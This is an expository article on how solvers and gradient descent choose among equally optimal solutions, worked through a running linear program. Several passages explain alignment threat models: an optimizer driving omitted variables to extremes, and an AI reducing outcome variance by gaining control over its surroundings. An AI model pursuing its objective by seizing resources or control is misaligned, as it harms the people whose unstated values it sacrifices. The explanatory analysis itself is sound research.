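# How solvers and gradient descent choose among equally optimal solutions

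## Objectives that leave the answer open

Mathematical optimization is the search for values of variables that make a quantity, called the objective, as large or as small as possible. Constraints usually limit the search. For example, a factory has limited machine hours, and a diet must contain enough protein. The points that satisfy every constraint form the feasible region, and any point in it with the best objective value is an optimum. Unlike typical textbook examples, which have one optimum, many practical problems have infinitely many. These all have the same objective value, so the one a computer returns depends on the method it runs.

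A tie between optimal solutions often hardly matters, since a company with two equally cheap delivery schedules can use either. It matters more when the solutions differ in something people care about but the objective leaves out. Neural networks are an extreme case. They often have so many parameters (adjustable numbers) that a great many settings reach exactly the same training error, as Zhao notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning. Those settings can behave differently on inputs outside the training data.

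### Linear programs and a running example

Ties are easiest to study in a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective is a weighted sum of the variables and whose constraints are all linear equations or inequalities. The feasible region has flat sides, like a polygon. A vertex is a corner of the region, a feasible point that does not lie between two other feasible points. A face is the set of feasible points at which some linear function reaches its maximum, so corners, edges and whole sides are all faces. The optimal set of a linear program, the set of all its optima, is therefore a face.

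A linear program with two optimal solutions has infinitely many. Suppose that two feasible points u and v both reach the best value M. Any point between them has the form λu + (1 − λ)v, with λ between 0 and 1, and because the objective is linear, its value there is λM + (1 − λ)M = M. If the feasible region is bounded, at least one optimal solution is a vertex. This is because every feasible point is a weighted average of vertices, so its objective value is the same weighted average of the values at those vertices and cannot exceed the largest of them. However, other optimal solutions need not be vertices, and a method need not return a vertex.

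The following problem will serve as the running example:

maximize x + y

subject to x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, 0 ≤ z ≤ 10.

The variable z appears only in its bounds. The feasible region is a prism formed by stretching the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the x–y plane along the z axis from 0 to 10. The best value of the objective is 1, and the optimal set is all points (t, 1 − t, z) with t between 0 and 1 and z between 0 and 10. This set is the slanted side of the prism, a rectangle with vertices (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 10), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 10). It has two flat directions, which are directions in which the variables can move without changing the objective. One raises x while lowering y by the same amount, and the other changes z alone.

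The objective leaves open both the split between x and y and the value of z, so the points (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 5) and (0.2, 0.8, 3.7) are equally correct. Methods that need a starting point begin at (0.1, 0.3, 2), which is feasible and has an objective value of 0.4. Each method is interesting for where on the rectangle it stops, especially whether z ends at one of its limits, somewhere in the middle, or still at 2.

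### Trained models as optimization problems

Developers train neural networks with gradient descent or one of its relatives. The method starts from some setting θ of the parameters, computes how fast the loss L (a measure of error) changes as each parameter changes, and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old),

where ∇L, the gradient, is the list of those rates of change and η is the step size. It repeats this until the loss stops falling.

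In a two-parameter problem from Zhao's monograph, the loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)² is zero at every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, so all of these points are equally optimal. The point on the line with the smallest Euclidean length is (1/5, 2/5), and the point with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 1/2). Gradient descent can approach either one, depending on how the programmer encodes the two parameters, even though the loss contains no term for length or absolute values. This tendency toward particular optimal solutions is usually called implicit bias. Zhao calls it implicit regularization and cautions that it is not necessarily helpful.

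Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers have judged training methods too much by their speed and too little by the kind of solution they reach. They contrast neural networks with convex problems, roughly those whose loss surface is a single bowl, where they say the method affects only how fast training reaches a solution. That contrast holds if the bowl has a single lowest point. The running example is also convex, but the bottom of its bowl is flat, so the method still determines which solution training reaches.

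A language model goes through this process more than once. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further for a narrower purpose, either on chosen example responses or to increase a reward, which is a numerical score for the model's own responses. A policy is a model viewed only as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, ignoring its parameters.

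Maximizing the average reward on one prompt is a linear program. The variables are the probabilities of the possible responses, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and the objective is the sum of these probabilities weighted by reward. In the running example, x and y can be read as the probabilities of two good responses with reward 1, with the remaining probability going to a bad response with reward 0. The average reward is then x + y, so every policy that never gives the bad response is optimal, whether it always gives the same good response or alternates between the two. The example's starting point corresponds to a model that gives the good responses with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3 and the bad one with probability 0.6.

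Equally rewarded policies can still lie at different distances from the model that training began with, the reference model. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a new distribution q and a reference distribution p it is

KL(q, p) = Σ q log(q/p),

with the sum running over all responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as q puts probability on responses that were rare under p. With the starting probabilities above as p, a policy that always gives the first good response has a divergence of log(1/0.1), about 2.30. For a policy that always gives the second, it is log(1/0.3), about 1.20. Both earn the full reward.

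### Three ways to go unmentioned

People say that an objective "leaves something out" in at least three situations, and the mathematics differs from one to the next.

The simplest case is a variable that appears in neither the objective nor any constraint involving other variables. In the running example, z is free in this sense. Whatever x and y are, z can take any value from 0 to 10 without changing the objective, so the method alone determines which value comes out.

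A constraint can also link a variable that is absent from the objective to variables that are present. If x + y ≤ 1 in the running example becomes x + y + z/10 ≤ 1, raising z lowers the limit on x + y. The best value is still 1, but only points with z = 0 attain it. If the constraint is x + y ≤ 1 + z/10 instead, raising z raises the limit, and every optimum has z = 10. In both versions, any method that solves the problem exactly will set z to an extreme of its range. The link has this effect only where it limits x + y. If we keep x + y ≤ 1 and add x + y + z ≤ 5, the new constraint doesn't lower the limit on x + y until z exceeds 4, so z can still lie anywhere from 0 to 4 at the optimum.

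In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a general model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective covers only some of them. A resource constraint links the attributes, tightening whenever any of them rises. The authors proved that if the robot's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the optimization would not have converged.

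Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. If no attribute can fall below zero, only one solution maximizes the sum of those two, with each at about 7.07 and diversity and well-being at zero. The sum of all four is then about 14.1, whereas setting each to 5 would have given 20.

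In the remaining situation, the objective leaves some of the model's behavior open, because training measures its outputs on only some inputs, while the same parameters also produce its outputs on all the others. In Zhao's two-parameter problem, w₁ + 2w₂ can be seen as the model's output for the input (1, 2), which training requires to equal 1. The loss does not measure the output for the input (1, 0), which is w₁ and equals 0.2 at one of the two solutions given earlier and 0 at the other. This output remains open even though both parameters affect the loss and so neither is free in the way that z is. Similarly, when a developer fine-tunes a language model on computer code, the examples contain no medical questions, but the parameters that training adjusts to improve the code also produce the model's answers to those questions.

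### Russell's claim about extreme values

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that when an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He added that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. Since nobody can list everything that people care about, this warning is relevant to almost any objective a developer might give a powerful AI system.

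Whether Russell's claim is true depends on the kind of omission and, for free variables, on the selection rule, which is how a method picks one optimum among many. In the running example, a method that returns z = 10 supports the claim and one that returns z = 2 does not, though both solve the problem.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, supported the claim with the theorem that a linear program reaches its maximum at a vertex, and suggested that the best solution to a goal tends to lie on a vertex, edge or larger face of the space of possibilities for similar reasons. The theorem is correct but doesn't establish the claim, because every point of the optimal rectangle in the running example lies on a face, including those with z in the middle of its range. Soares's example is a machine with the goal of producing as many signs of human happiness as possible, which would do best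 by making huge numbers of tiny puppets that imitate happy people and take few resources to make. The goal doesn't mention size, but size goes to an extreme because smaller puppets leave room for more of them. Size is therefore a linked variable, which supports the conclusion more strongly than the theorem does and without relying on it.

Links of this kind can be hard to spot. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, begins by doubting Russell's claim for modest targets. An AI system that must make as many widgets as possible gains from taking over the world's resources. One that must make exactly 15 could apparently do so by ordinary means and leave everything else alone, so that many policies would tie. The post then adds chance. If v is the number of widgets and the score is −(v − 15)², the expected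 score is

−var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

The second term is zero for every policy that makes 15 widgets on average, but the variance remains, and a policy can reduce it further by gaining more control over its surroundings. This means the objective strictly ranks policies that looked equally good, with the most controlling at the top. So one has to check that solutions are equally optimal before asking how a method chooses among them.

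Formal work on badly specified objectives also has to address how optimizers choose among equally good solutions. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer as any process that, as its power grows, concentrates probability on the outcomes that score highest under its objective. It calls an objective catastrophic if every such optimizer, from every starting distribution, drives human value to its minimum. In one example, two trains meet at a railway junction. People assign 0.9 to letting both go straight and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. The AI system's objective matches people's scores for every outcome except the crash, which it scores at 1.0. The crash is the only maximum, so every optimizer ends there. If the objective also gave 1.0 to letting both trains go straight, one optimizer could settle on the safe outcome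 and another on the crash, and the objective would no longer be catastrophic by this definition. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that an objective can do harm under some optimizers and good under others.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes brings about catastrophe. To break ties, the paper assumes that all possible distributions over outcomes are listed in an order fixed in advance, and that the agent takes the first one that earns the maximum reward. The order affects the choice only when there are ties, and it carries no information about what the designer wants. The starting point of fine-tuning may well carry some, since pretraining on human writing has already shaped it, so a method that stops close to that point could keep part of what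 the designer wants but the reward omits.

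## Why the simplex method returns a vertex

The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, is still one of the main ways to solve linear programs. It moves from one vertex of the feasible region to a neighboring one, never making the objective worse, and stops when a test shows that the current vertex is optimal. Its final answer is therefore an optimal vertex, as Güler, den Hertog and colleagues (1993) note in *Degeneracy in interior point methods for linear programming*. In the running example, it returns one of the four corners of the optimal rectangle.

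### Why an optimal vertex exists

The averaging argument given earlier works only when the feasible region is bounded. More generally, if a linear program has an optimum and its feasible region has at least one vertex, then some vertex is optimal.

If the feasible region has a vertex, we can move from any optimal point p to an optimal vertex. Call a constraint tight if it holds with equality at p. If the tight constraints determine p uniquely, p is already a vertex. Otherwise, there is a direction d along which they all stay tight, and a small enough step from p along d or against it remains feasible. The objective cannot change along d, because if a step one way lowered it, a step the other way would raise it above the best value. We can therefore keep moving until another constraint becomes tight. This must happen in at least one of the two directions, since a region with a vertex cannot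 contain an entire line. The new point is still optimal and has one more independent tight constraint. In a problem with n variables, we reach a vertex after at most n such moves.

At (0.5, 0.5, 5) in the running example, only x + y ≤ 1 is tight. Lowering z leads to (0.5, 0.5, 0), and then raising x while lowering y leads to (1, 0, 0). Other directions lead to the other three corners.

An optimal solution can be a vertex only if the feasible region has one. If z had no bounds, the prism would extend forever in both directions. The problem would still have optimal solutions, but none would be a vertex.

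### Basic variables and reduced costs

The simplex method works with equations, so it first turns x + y ≤ 1 into

x + y + s = 1, s ≥ 0,

where s, called a slack variable, is the unused part of the limit. It handles simple bounds such as 0 ≤ z ≤ 10 separately.

In a problem with m independent equations, the simplex method selects m basic variables, which together form the basis. It sets each of the other variables, called nonbasic variables, to one of its bounds, and the equations then determine the values of the basic variables. If the resulting point satisfies every bound, it is a basic feasible solution, which is the algebraic name for a vertex. Most nonbasic variables are usually zero, so a basic solution has few nonzero values. Güler and colleagues mention that this can be useful in itself, for instance to a manager who wants to make only a few products.

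The running example has one equation, so it has one basic variable. The simplest starting basis contains only s. With x, y and z at zero, s equals 1, and the method starts at the origin. It can't start at (0.1, 0.3, 2) because x, y, z and s all lie strictly inside their bounds there, and a basic solution allows only one variable to do that.

The reduced cost of a nonbasic variable is the rate at which the objective changes when that variable rises and the basic variables adjust to keep the equations true. The formula, which also appears in *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory* (2014), is

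reduced cost of variable j = c_j − c_B B⁻¹A_j.

Here c_j is the variable's coefficient in the objective, and A_j is the column of its coefficients in the equations. B is the matrix of the basic variables' columns, and c_B lists their coefficients in the objective. The first term is the direct effect of raising the variable, and the second accounts for the resulting adjustments to the basic variables. At the origin the only basic variable is s, whose coefficient in the objective is 0, so the reduced costs are 1 for x, 1 for y and 0 for z.

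### One iteration from the origin

The simplex method begins each iteration by checking the reduced costs. In a maximization problem, a variable at its lower bound can improve the objective only if its reduced cost is positive, and one at its upper bound only if its reduced cost is negative. At the origin, x and y qualify but z does not.

The method then chooses one of the qualifying variables to enter the basis. Suppose it chooses x. The equation gives s = 1 − x, so s falls as x rises from 0. The ratio test finds how far x can rise before some basic variable reaches a bound. Here s reaches 0 when x reaches 1, so s leaves the basis and x takes its place. This exchange, called a pivot, moves the method along an edge of the prism from the origin to (1, 0, 0).

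At the new vertex x is basic, with x = 1 − y − s. Substituting this into the objective gives

x + y = 1 − s.

The reduced costs are now 0 for y, −1 for s and 0 for z. All three variables are at their lower bounds and none has a positive reduced cost, so the method stops. The answer is optimal because the rewritten objective is 1 − s and s cannot be negative, so no feasible point has a value above 1.

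If the method had chosen y at the start, the same steps would have led to (0, 1, 0). Either solution, read as a policy, always gives one of the two good responses and never the other.

The simplex method returns the first optimal vertex it reaches, without comparing it with any others. No pivot can raise the objective from there, so either the optimality test succeeds at once, or the method makes pivots that change the basis without moving the point until the test succeeds.

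### Signs of other optimal solutions

The final reduced costs show that (1, 0, 0) may not be the only optimum. Because y has a reduced cost of 0, bringing it into the basis leaves the objective unchanged. As y rises, x falls by the same amount, and the ratio test stops the move at (0, 1, 0). Every point on the segment between these two vertices is optimal. A user who wants to explore the optimal face can continue pivoting on variables with zero reduced cost, but the standard method stops at (1, 0, 0) because further pivots would not improve the objective.

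If every nonbasic variable that can move has a nonzero reduced cost when the method stops, the optimum is unique, because any move away from it lowers the objective. But a zero reduced cost doesn't guarantee a second optimum, because a basic variable may already be at a bound and prevent any movement. Güler and colleagues use the term dual degeneracy for problems with too few nonzero reduced costs, and give an example in which the optimal face is a line segment.

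Like y, z has a reduced cost of 0, but it appears in no equation. Its column therefore contains only zeros, and raising z doesn't change any basic variable. The equations can't determine its value, so z can never be basic. If the method did raise z, only z's upper bound would limit the increase, so z would go from 0 to 10 and the basis would stay the same.

The reduced cost of z is 0 at every basis, so the method normally doesn't choose z to enter the basis, and z stays at the bound where it starts. The answer is (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) if z starts at 0, and (1, 0, 10) or (0, 1, 10) if it starts at its upper bound.

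### What decides which vertex comes out

The starting basis has the most direct effect, since a method that starts at an optimal vertex may stop without moving. When no feasible basis is obvious, a preliminary procedure, Phase I, finds one. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplex method as a class of algorithms in which a pivot rule governs each move after Phase I. *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method* (2022) distinguishes variants by their pivot rule and by how they find the initial vertex.

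One classic pivot rule picks the variable with the largest reduced cost (the most negative one when minimizing). The steepest-edge rule picks the edge along which the objective improves most per unit of distance, and the devex rule approximates it with less computation. According to *Learning to Pivot as a Smart Expert* (2023), steepest edge is the most widely used rule in modern simplex solvers. In the running example, x and y tie under both the largest-reduced-cost and steepest-edge rules. A solver that breaks ties by taking the variable listed first returns (1, 0, 0) if that variable is x and (0, 1, 0) if it is y.

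The units of measurement can also affect which vertex is returned. If a user replaces x with u = 2x, the objective becomes 0.5u + y and the constraint becomes 0.5u + y ≤ 1. The reduced costs at the origin are now 0.5 for u and 1 for y, so the largest-reduced-cost rule chooses y and returns (0, 1, 0). Bland's rule, which takes the lowest-numbered variable that can improve the objective, chooses u and returns u = 2, or x = 1, which is also optimal.

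Bland's rule handles degeneracy, which arises when a basic variable is at one of its bounds. Suppose a user adds the redundant constraint x ≤ 1 to the running example, and the solver treats it as an equation with a slack variable, r. As x rises from the origin, r and s reach zero together. If r leaves the basis, y still has a reduced cost of 1 at (1, 0, 0). The method brings y into the basis but cannot raise it above 0 because s is already 0. The optimality test succeeds only after this pivot, which doesn't move the point.

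In harder problems, a series of such pivots can return to an earlier basis and repeat forever, which is called cycling. *Multiple object tracking with context awareness* (2014) states the theorem that the simplex method always terminates under Bland's rule. Anti-cycling rules like this perform poorly in practice, according to *Learning to Pivot as a Smart Expert*, and solvers can instead change the problem's numbers slightly. For example, adding a small random amount to the constraints' right-hand sides removes degeneracy with probability one, according to *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory*. Bach and colleagues proved that, under assumptions about how users scale their data, the average number of steps grows only polynomially for a simplex method with perturbed bounds. Such a perturbation can also change the method's path and therefore the optimal vertex where it stops.

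Changing the objective breaks the tie between x and y, but changing the right-hand side of x + y ≤ 1 to 1.0001 doesn't. If a solver adds 0.0001z to the objective, z goes to 10, and if it subtracts 0.0001z, z goes to 0. When the solver later removes the change, the reduced cost of z returns to 0 and z keeps its value. If the solver chooses the sign at random, whether z ends at 0 or 10 is also random.

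### Whether z is extreme or left at its default

Russell warned about systems that set unconstrained variables to extreme values. The simplex method fits this warning on the running example, where it always returns z at 0 or 10. It also leaves z at its default, because z ends wherever it started. Both descriptions are accurate because the simplex method can only start a variable like z at one of its bounds.

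An extreme value in a simplex solution is therefore weak evidence that optimizing the objective moved the variable there. The reduced cost is better evidence. In the linked version of the example, the constraint is x + y + z/10 ≤ 1. When x is basic, the reduced cost of z is −0.1, because each unit of z reduces x by 0.1. If the method starts with z at 10, it first brings x or y into the basis and then lowers z to 0, its value at every optimum of this version. In the original example, the reduced cost of z is 0, and its final value depends only on the starting point.

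The difference matters to anyone who cares about z. If z were the amount of a pollutant and the solver started it at 0, leaving it there would do no harm. But in a linked problem where pollution raised the limit on x + y, the method would increase z from 0.

### What presolvers do with unused variables

In practice, the solver may remove z before the simplex method starts. Many solvers first run a presolver, a program that simplifies the problem and later converts the solution of the smaller problem into a solution of the original. A variable that appears in no constraint has an empty column, and *Presolve Analysis of Linear Programs Prior to Applying an Interior Point Method* lists removing empty columns as a standard step. The presolver fixes the variable at some value, deletes it, and puts the value back at the end.

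*Presolving for GPU-Accelerated First-Order LP Solvers* (Cederberg and Boyd, 2026) distinguishes simplifications that preserve every optimal solution from more aggressive ones that are guaranteed to preserve only at least one. The paper's example of an aggressive simplification involves a variable that has a zero coefficient in the objective and that no constraint prevents from rising. A presolver may fix this variable at its upper bound, even though other optimal solutions give it other values. In the running example, this step would set z to 10 and discard the rest of the optimal rectangle.

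Users accept this loss because presolving saves time. Cederberg and Boyd tested their presolver with a solver that runs on graphics processors. On the largest problems in two standard collections, it cut average total solving time by a factor of more than 2.5 in one collection and more than 9 in the other.

Published source code shows that developers have settled the value of an unused variable in different ways. In a 2021 version of GLOP, the linear programming solver of Google, the presolver picks the upper bound if it is finite, and a comment beside the code reads "Any feasible value will do." IBM's *CoinPresolveEmpty.cpp* (2002), part of the open-source COIN-OR software, picks the lower bound if it is finite. It first rounds very small costs to zero, so a variable that barely counts in the objective gets the same treatment. Makhorin, in *glpnpp03.c*, a file of the GNU Linear Programming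 Kit (GLPK), picks whichever of two finite bounds is smaller in absolute value. The values that follow from these rules are:

| Presolve code | z from 0 to 10 | z from −5 to 3 | z without bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOP, by Google | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| COIN-OR, by IBM | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| GLPK, by Makhorin | 0 | 3 | 0 |

All three rules return an end of the range whenever the variable has a finite bound. They use only the variable's cost and bounds, so a user's starting value for z has no effect. The mathematics of linear programs doesn't require these rules, and a presolver that chose 0 whenever the range includes it would be just as correct. For a range from −5 to 3, that choice would be at neither end, so the final answer to the full problem would not be a vertex, even if the simplex method had solved the reduced problem.

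Presolving can also determine the choice between x and y. These variables have identical columns and costs, and Cederberg and Boyd list merging variables with parallel columns among the common simplifications. A presolver can replace x and y with a single variable w = x + y, for which the simplex method finds w = 1. The split between x and y then depends on how the presolver converts w back into two variables.

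## Why interior-point methods approach the center of the optimal face

Interior-point methods move through the inside of the feasible region and reach its boundary only in the limit. They became competitive with the simplex method after 1984, when Narendra Karmarkar announced one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Many of them follow a curve, called the central path, to the middle of the optimal face. In the running example, the curve ends at (1/2, 1/2, 5), where z is halfway between its bounds even though it doesn't affect the objective.

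### The logarithmic barrier

To stay inside the region, a method has to keep every variable and every slack positive. One way is to add their logarithms to the objective, multiplied by a positive number μ. The running example then becomes

maximize x + y + μ [log x + log y + log(1 − x − y) + log z + log(10 − z)].

The added term is the logarithmic barrier. A logarithm falls to minus infinity as its argument approaches zero, so the maximum can't lie on the boundary. Each μ has only one maximum because the sum of the logarithms is strictly concave, meaning that its value halfway between two different points is always higher than the average of its values at those points. The central path is the set of these maximum points for all positive μ.

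Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives μ/z = μ/(10 − z), so z = 5 for every μ. The barrier is the only term that contains z, so it determines z however small μ becomes. The derivatives for x and y give x = y and

1 + μ/x − μ/(1 − 2x) = 0,

whose positive solution is x = [1 − 3μ + √(1 + 2μ + 9μ²)]/4.

| μ | x and y | z | x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 5 | 0.732 |
| 0.1 | 0.459 | 5 | 0.918 |
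| 0.01 | 0.495 | 5 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 0.4995 | 5 | 0.999 |

For very large μ, the path is near (1/3, 1/3, 5), which maximizes the barrier alone. As μ goes to 0, the path approaches (1/2, 1/2, 5). A term can determine which of the tied solutions is reached even as its weight shrinks to zero, because the original objective has the same value at all of them. The same is true of the entropy and KL penalties that developers add when training language models.

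### Each variable times its dual slack equals μ

To see where the path ends in general, we write a linear program as maximizing c·v subject to Av = b and v ≥ 0, where v is a list of n variables. In this form, the running example's five variables are x, y, z and the slacks s = 1 − x − y and w = 10 − z.

Now attach a price to each equation and let p be the list of prices. The dual slack of variable j is

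d_j = A_j·p − c_j.

This is the reduced cost with its sign reversed, except that the prices can now be any numbers and needn't come from a basis. If all the dual slacks are nonnegative, b·p is an upper bound on the objective, because

b·p − c·v = Σ v_j d_j ≥ 0.

The dual problem is to find the prices that give the lowest such bound. The duality gap is the difference between the bound and the objective. When the gap is zero, v and p are both optimal and every product v_j d_j is zero.

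With the barrier added, the condition for a maximum subject to Av = b is c_j + μ/v_j = A_j·p for every j, where the prices are the Lagrange multipliers of the equations. Therefore d_j = μ/v_j, or

v_j d_j = μ for every j.

The central path thus satisfies the ordinary optimality conditions, except that each product equals μ instead of 0. The duality gap on the path is nμ. In the running example at μ = 0.01, the objective is 0.990, the bound is 1.040 and the gap is 0.05. Ye (1997), in *Interior Point Algorithms*, proves that these conditions have exactly one solution for each μ if the problem and its dual both have feasible points at which all variables and dual slacks are positive.

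### Which variables can be positive at an optimum

At an optimum, at least one of v_j and d_j is zero for each j, and sometimes both are. At the vertex (1, 0, 0), for example, both y and its dual slack are zero. Goldman and Tucker proved in 1956 that every linear program with an optimal solution has an optimal pair of v and d in which exactly one of v_j and d_j is positive for each j. Such a pair is called strictly complementary.

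The theorem splits the variables into group B, those that are positive in at least one optimal solution, and group N, those that are zero in all of them. Averaging suitable optimal solutions gives one in which every variable in B is positive. The remaining step is to show that each variable in N has a positive dual slack for some optimal prices.

Suppose v_j is zero in every optimal solution, and let M be the best value of the objective. Then maximizing v_j subject to the original constraints and c·v ≥ M gives 0. By duality for this second linear program, there are a list of numbers q and a number τ ≥ 0 such that b·q = τM and A_k·q − τc_k is at least 1 for k = j and at least 0 for every other k. If τ is positive, the prices q/τ are optimal in the original dual and give variable j a dual slack of at least 1/τ. If τ is 0, adding q to any optimal prices keeps them optimal and raises the dual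 slack of variable j by at least 1. Averaging the prices found this way for all the variables in N completes the pair.

In the running example, N contains only s, which is zero at every optimum and has a dual slack of 1. The other variables, x, y, z and w, are in B. If the constraint is x + y + z/10 ≤ 1 instead, z moves to N and its dual slack approaches 0.1. On the central path, z is then about μ/0.1, or 10μ, so it goes to 0 with μ. The objective therefore drives a linked variable to its limit, while the barrier places a free one in the middle.

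### Why the path ends at the analytic center

The analytic center of the optimal face is the optimal solution that maximizes the product of the variables in B. The product omits the variables in N because they are zero everywhere on the face. On the optimal rectangle, where x + y = 1, the product is xyz(10 − z), which is largest at (1/2, 1/2, 5).

The proof that the path always ends there, which follows Ye's, compares a point (v, d) on the path with an arbitrary optimal pair (v*, d*). Since v and v* satisfy the same equations, A(v − v*) = 0. The difference d − d* is a weighted sum of the rows of A, so it is perpendicular to v − v*:

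Σ (v_j − v*_j)(d_j − d*_j) = 0.

On the path the products v_j d_j add up to nμ, and at the optimum the products v*_j d*_j add up to 0. Multiplying out therefore gives

Σ_B v*_j d_j + Σ_N d*_j v_j = nμ.

Dividing by μ and using v_j d_j = μ turns this into

Σ_B v*_j/v_j + Σ_N d*_j/d_j = n.

No term on the left is negative, so none can exceed n. Therefore v_j ≥ v*_j/n for each variable in B and d_j ≥ d*_j/n for each variable in N. If we take a strictly complementary pair as (v*, d*), these lower bounds are all positive. The variables in B thus stay away from zero, while those in N equal μ/d_j and go to zero. Ye also shows that the path stays bounded as μ falls, so it has at least one limit point, and any limit point is an optimal solution in which every variable in B is positive.

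The same equation shows which optimal solution it is. Its left side has n terms whose average is 1, and the product of nonnegative numbers with an average of 1 is at most 1. Hence

Π_B v*_j · Π_N d*_j ≤ Π_B v_j · Π_N d_j.

This still holds in the limit as μ goes to 0. The limiting dual slacks are themselves optimal, so we can use them as d*. The factors for N then cancel, which shows that no optimal solution has a larger product over B than the limit point does. Because the logarithm of the product is strictly concave, only one solution attains the maximum. All limit points therefore coincide, and the path converges to the analytic center. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) uses the same fact and calls it well known.

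Such a solution has as many nonzero variables as an optimal solution can have, whereas a vertex usually has few. The solver company Gurobi said this property is sometimes useful in a reply to Taejoon on its support forum, under the question *Determine the solution from the optimal facet in LP*. It added that by default its software then runs crossover, a step that moves the solution to a vertex.

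The central path is an unusual counterexample to Russell's claim, since it changes z but doesn't send it to either extreme. If z were the amount of a pollutant and the method started at 2, following the path would raise it to 5 without improving the objective. Similarly, the policy at the end of the path gives the two good responses equally often, although the starting model gave the second three times as often as the first.

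### Redundant constraints move the center

Suppose a user again adds the redundant constraint x ≤ 1 to the running example. The feasible region and the optimal rectangle stay the same, but the barrier gains the term μ log(1 − x). On the optimal rectangle 1 − x equals y, and the product to maximize becomes

x · y · (1 − x) · z(10 − z) = x(1 − x)² · z(10 − z).

The derivative of x(1 − x)² is (1 − x)(1 − 3x), so the maximum is at x = 1/3 and y = 2/3. The extra constraint has moved the center from (1/2, 1/2, 5) to (1/3, 2/3, 5).

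With k copies of the constraint x ≤ 1, the center is at x = 1/(k + 2), so eight copies put x at 0.1 and y at 0.9. Enough copies bring the center as close as we like to an edge of the rectangle. Using one copy each of x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 restores the symmetry and returns the center to x = y = 1/2. Even a constraint that is never close to tight can move the center. For example, adding z ≤ 20 moves it from z = 5 to about z = 4.23.

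The analytic center thus depends on the list of inequalities, not only on the shape they describe. As Güler and colleagues put it, the analytic center is not a geometric concept. The center of gravity depends only on the shape, but Ye points out that it is extremely hard to compute for a general region, which is one reason interior-point methods rely on the analytic center. Changing units does not affect the analytic center. Replacing x with u = 2x only doubles the product, so the maximum stays at the same point, but the same change could send the simplex method to a different vertex.

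A midpoint produced by an interior-point method is therefore no more neutral than a vertex. Adding a redundant limit on one probability but not the other changes the resulting policy. A presolver that removes redundant constraints would undo that change.

### Methods that follow the path loosely

Practical methods only approximate points on the central path. They take a Newton step toward the point for the current μ, reduce μ, and repeat, so the products v_j d_j differ from one another. Ye shows that if these differences stay within a fixed fraction of μ, every limit point still has all the variables in B positive. The limit points are therefore off the boundary of the optimal face, but this condition doesn't guarantee that they are at its center.

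If the products keep fixed ratios to one another as they shrink, the endpoint is a weighted center, which Gonzaga and Tapia (1992) describe in *On the Convergence of the Mizuno-Todd-Ye Algorithm to the Analytic Center* as the optimal solution that maximizes Σ_B ω_j log v_j, where the weights ω_j are proportional to the products. If the product for x stays 10 percent above the average and the product for y 10 percent below, the running example ends at x = 0.55 and y = 0.45.

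The iterates, the successive points a method computes, may not converge. Standard convergence proofs show that the duality gap goes to zero, but Gonzaga and Tapia stress that this doesn't imply that the iterates converge. In the running example, the gap could shrink to zero while z kept drifting between 4 and 6. Every limit point would be optimal, but the theory would not determine which one a user gets on stopping.

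Gonzaga and Tapia filled this gap for the widely studied algorithm of Mizuno, Todd and Ye, which alternates between two kinds of step. A predictor step aims for μ = 0 and goes as far as it can without leaving a neighborhood of the path. A corrector step then holds μ fixed and moves back toward the path. Close to the optimal face, the corrector acts on the variables in B almost like a Newton step toward the center of the face. Gonzaga and Tapia prove that each round eventually reduces the distance to the center to at most 0.8 of its previous value, plus an error that goes to zero, so the iterates converge to the analytic center.

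### Affine scaling and the starting point

These centering steps pull z to 5. Moving through the interior would not do so without them. The primal-dual affine scaling method, for example, omits them and always targets μ = 0. If its steps are infinitesimally small, all the products v_j d_j shrink at the same rate, so their ratios stay the same. Güler and colleagues report that the method then ends at the weighted center defined by those ratios. In the running example, x and y always have equal dual slacks, and so do z and w. Starting from (0.1, 0.3, 2), the method therefore keeps the ratio of x to y at 1 to 3 and leaves z at 2. It ends at (0.25, 0.75, 2), whatever the initial dual variables are.

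Affine scaling, an older and simpler related method that the Soviet mathematician I. I. Dikin introduced in 1967, uses only the original variables. It measures each variable in units of its current value, finds the direction of steepest improvement that preserves the equations, and moves a fixed fraction λ of the way to the boundary. Because z and w don't affect the objective and share no equation with x and y, z stays at 2. The increases in x and y are proportional to x² and y². With λ = 1/2, the first step halves s from 0.6 to 0.3 and splits the 0.3 between x and y in the ratio 1 to 9, giving (0.13, 0.57, 2). Further steps approach about (0.142, 0.858, 2).

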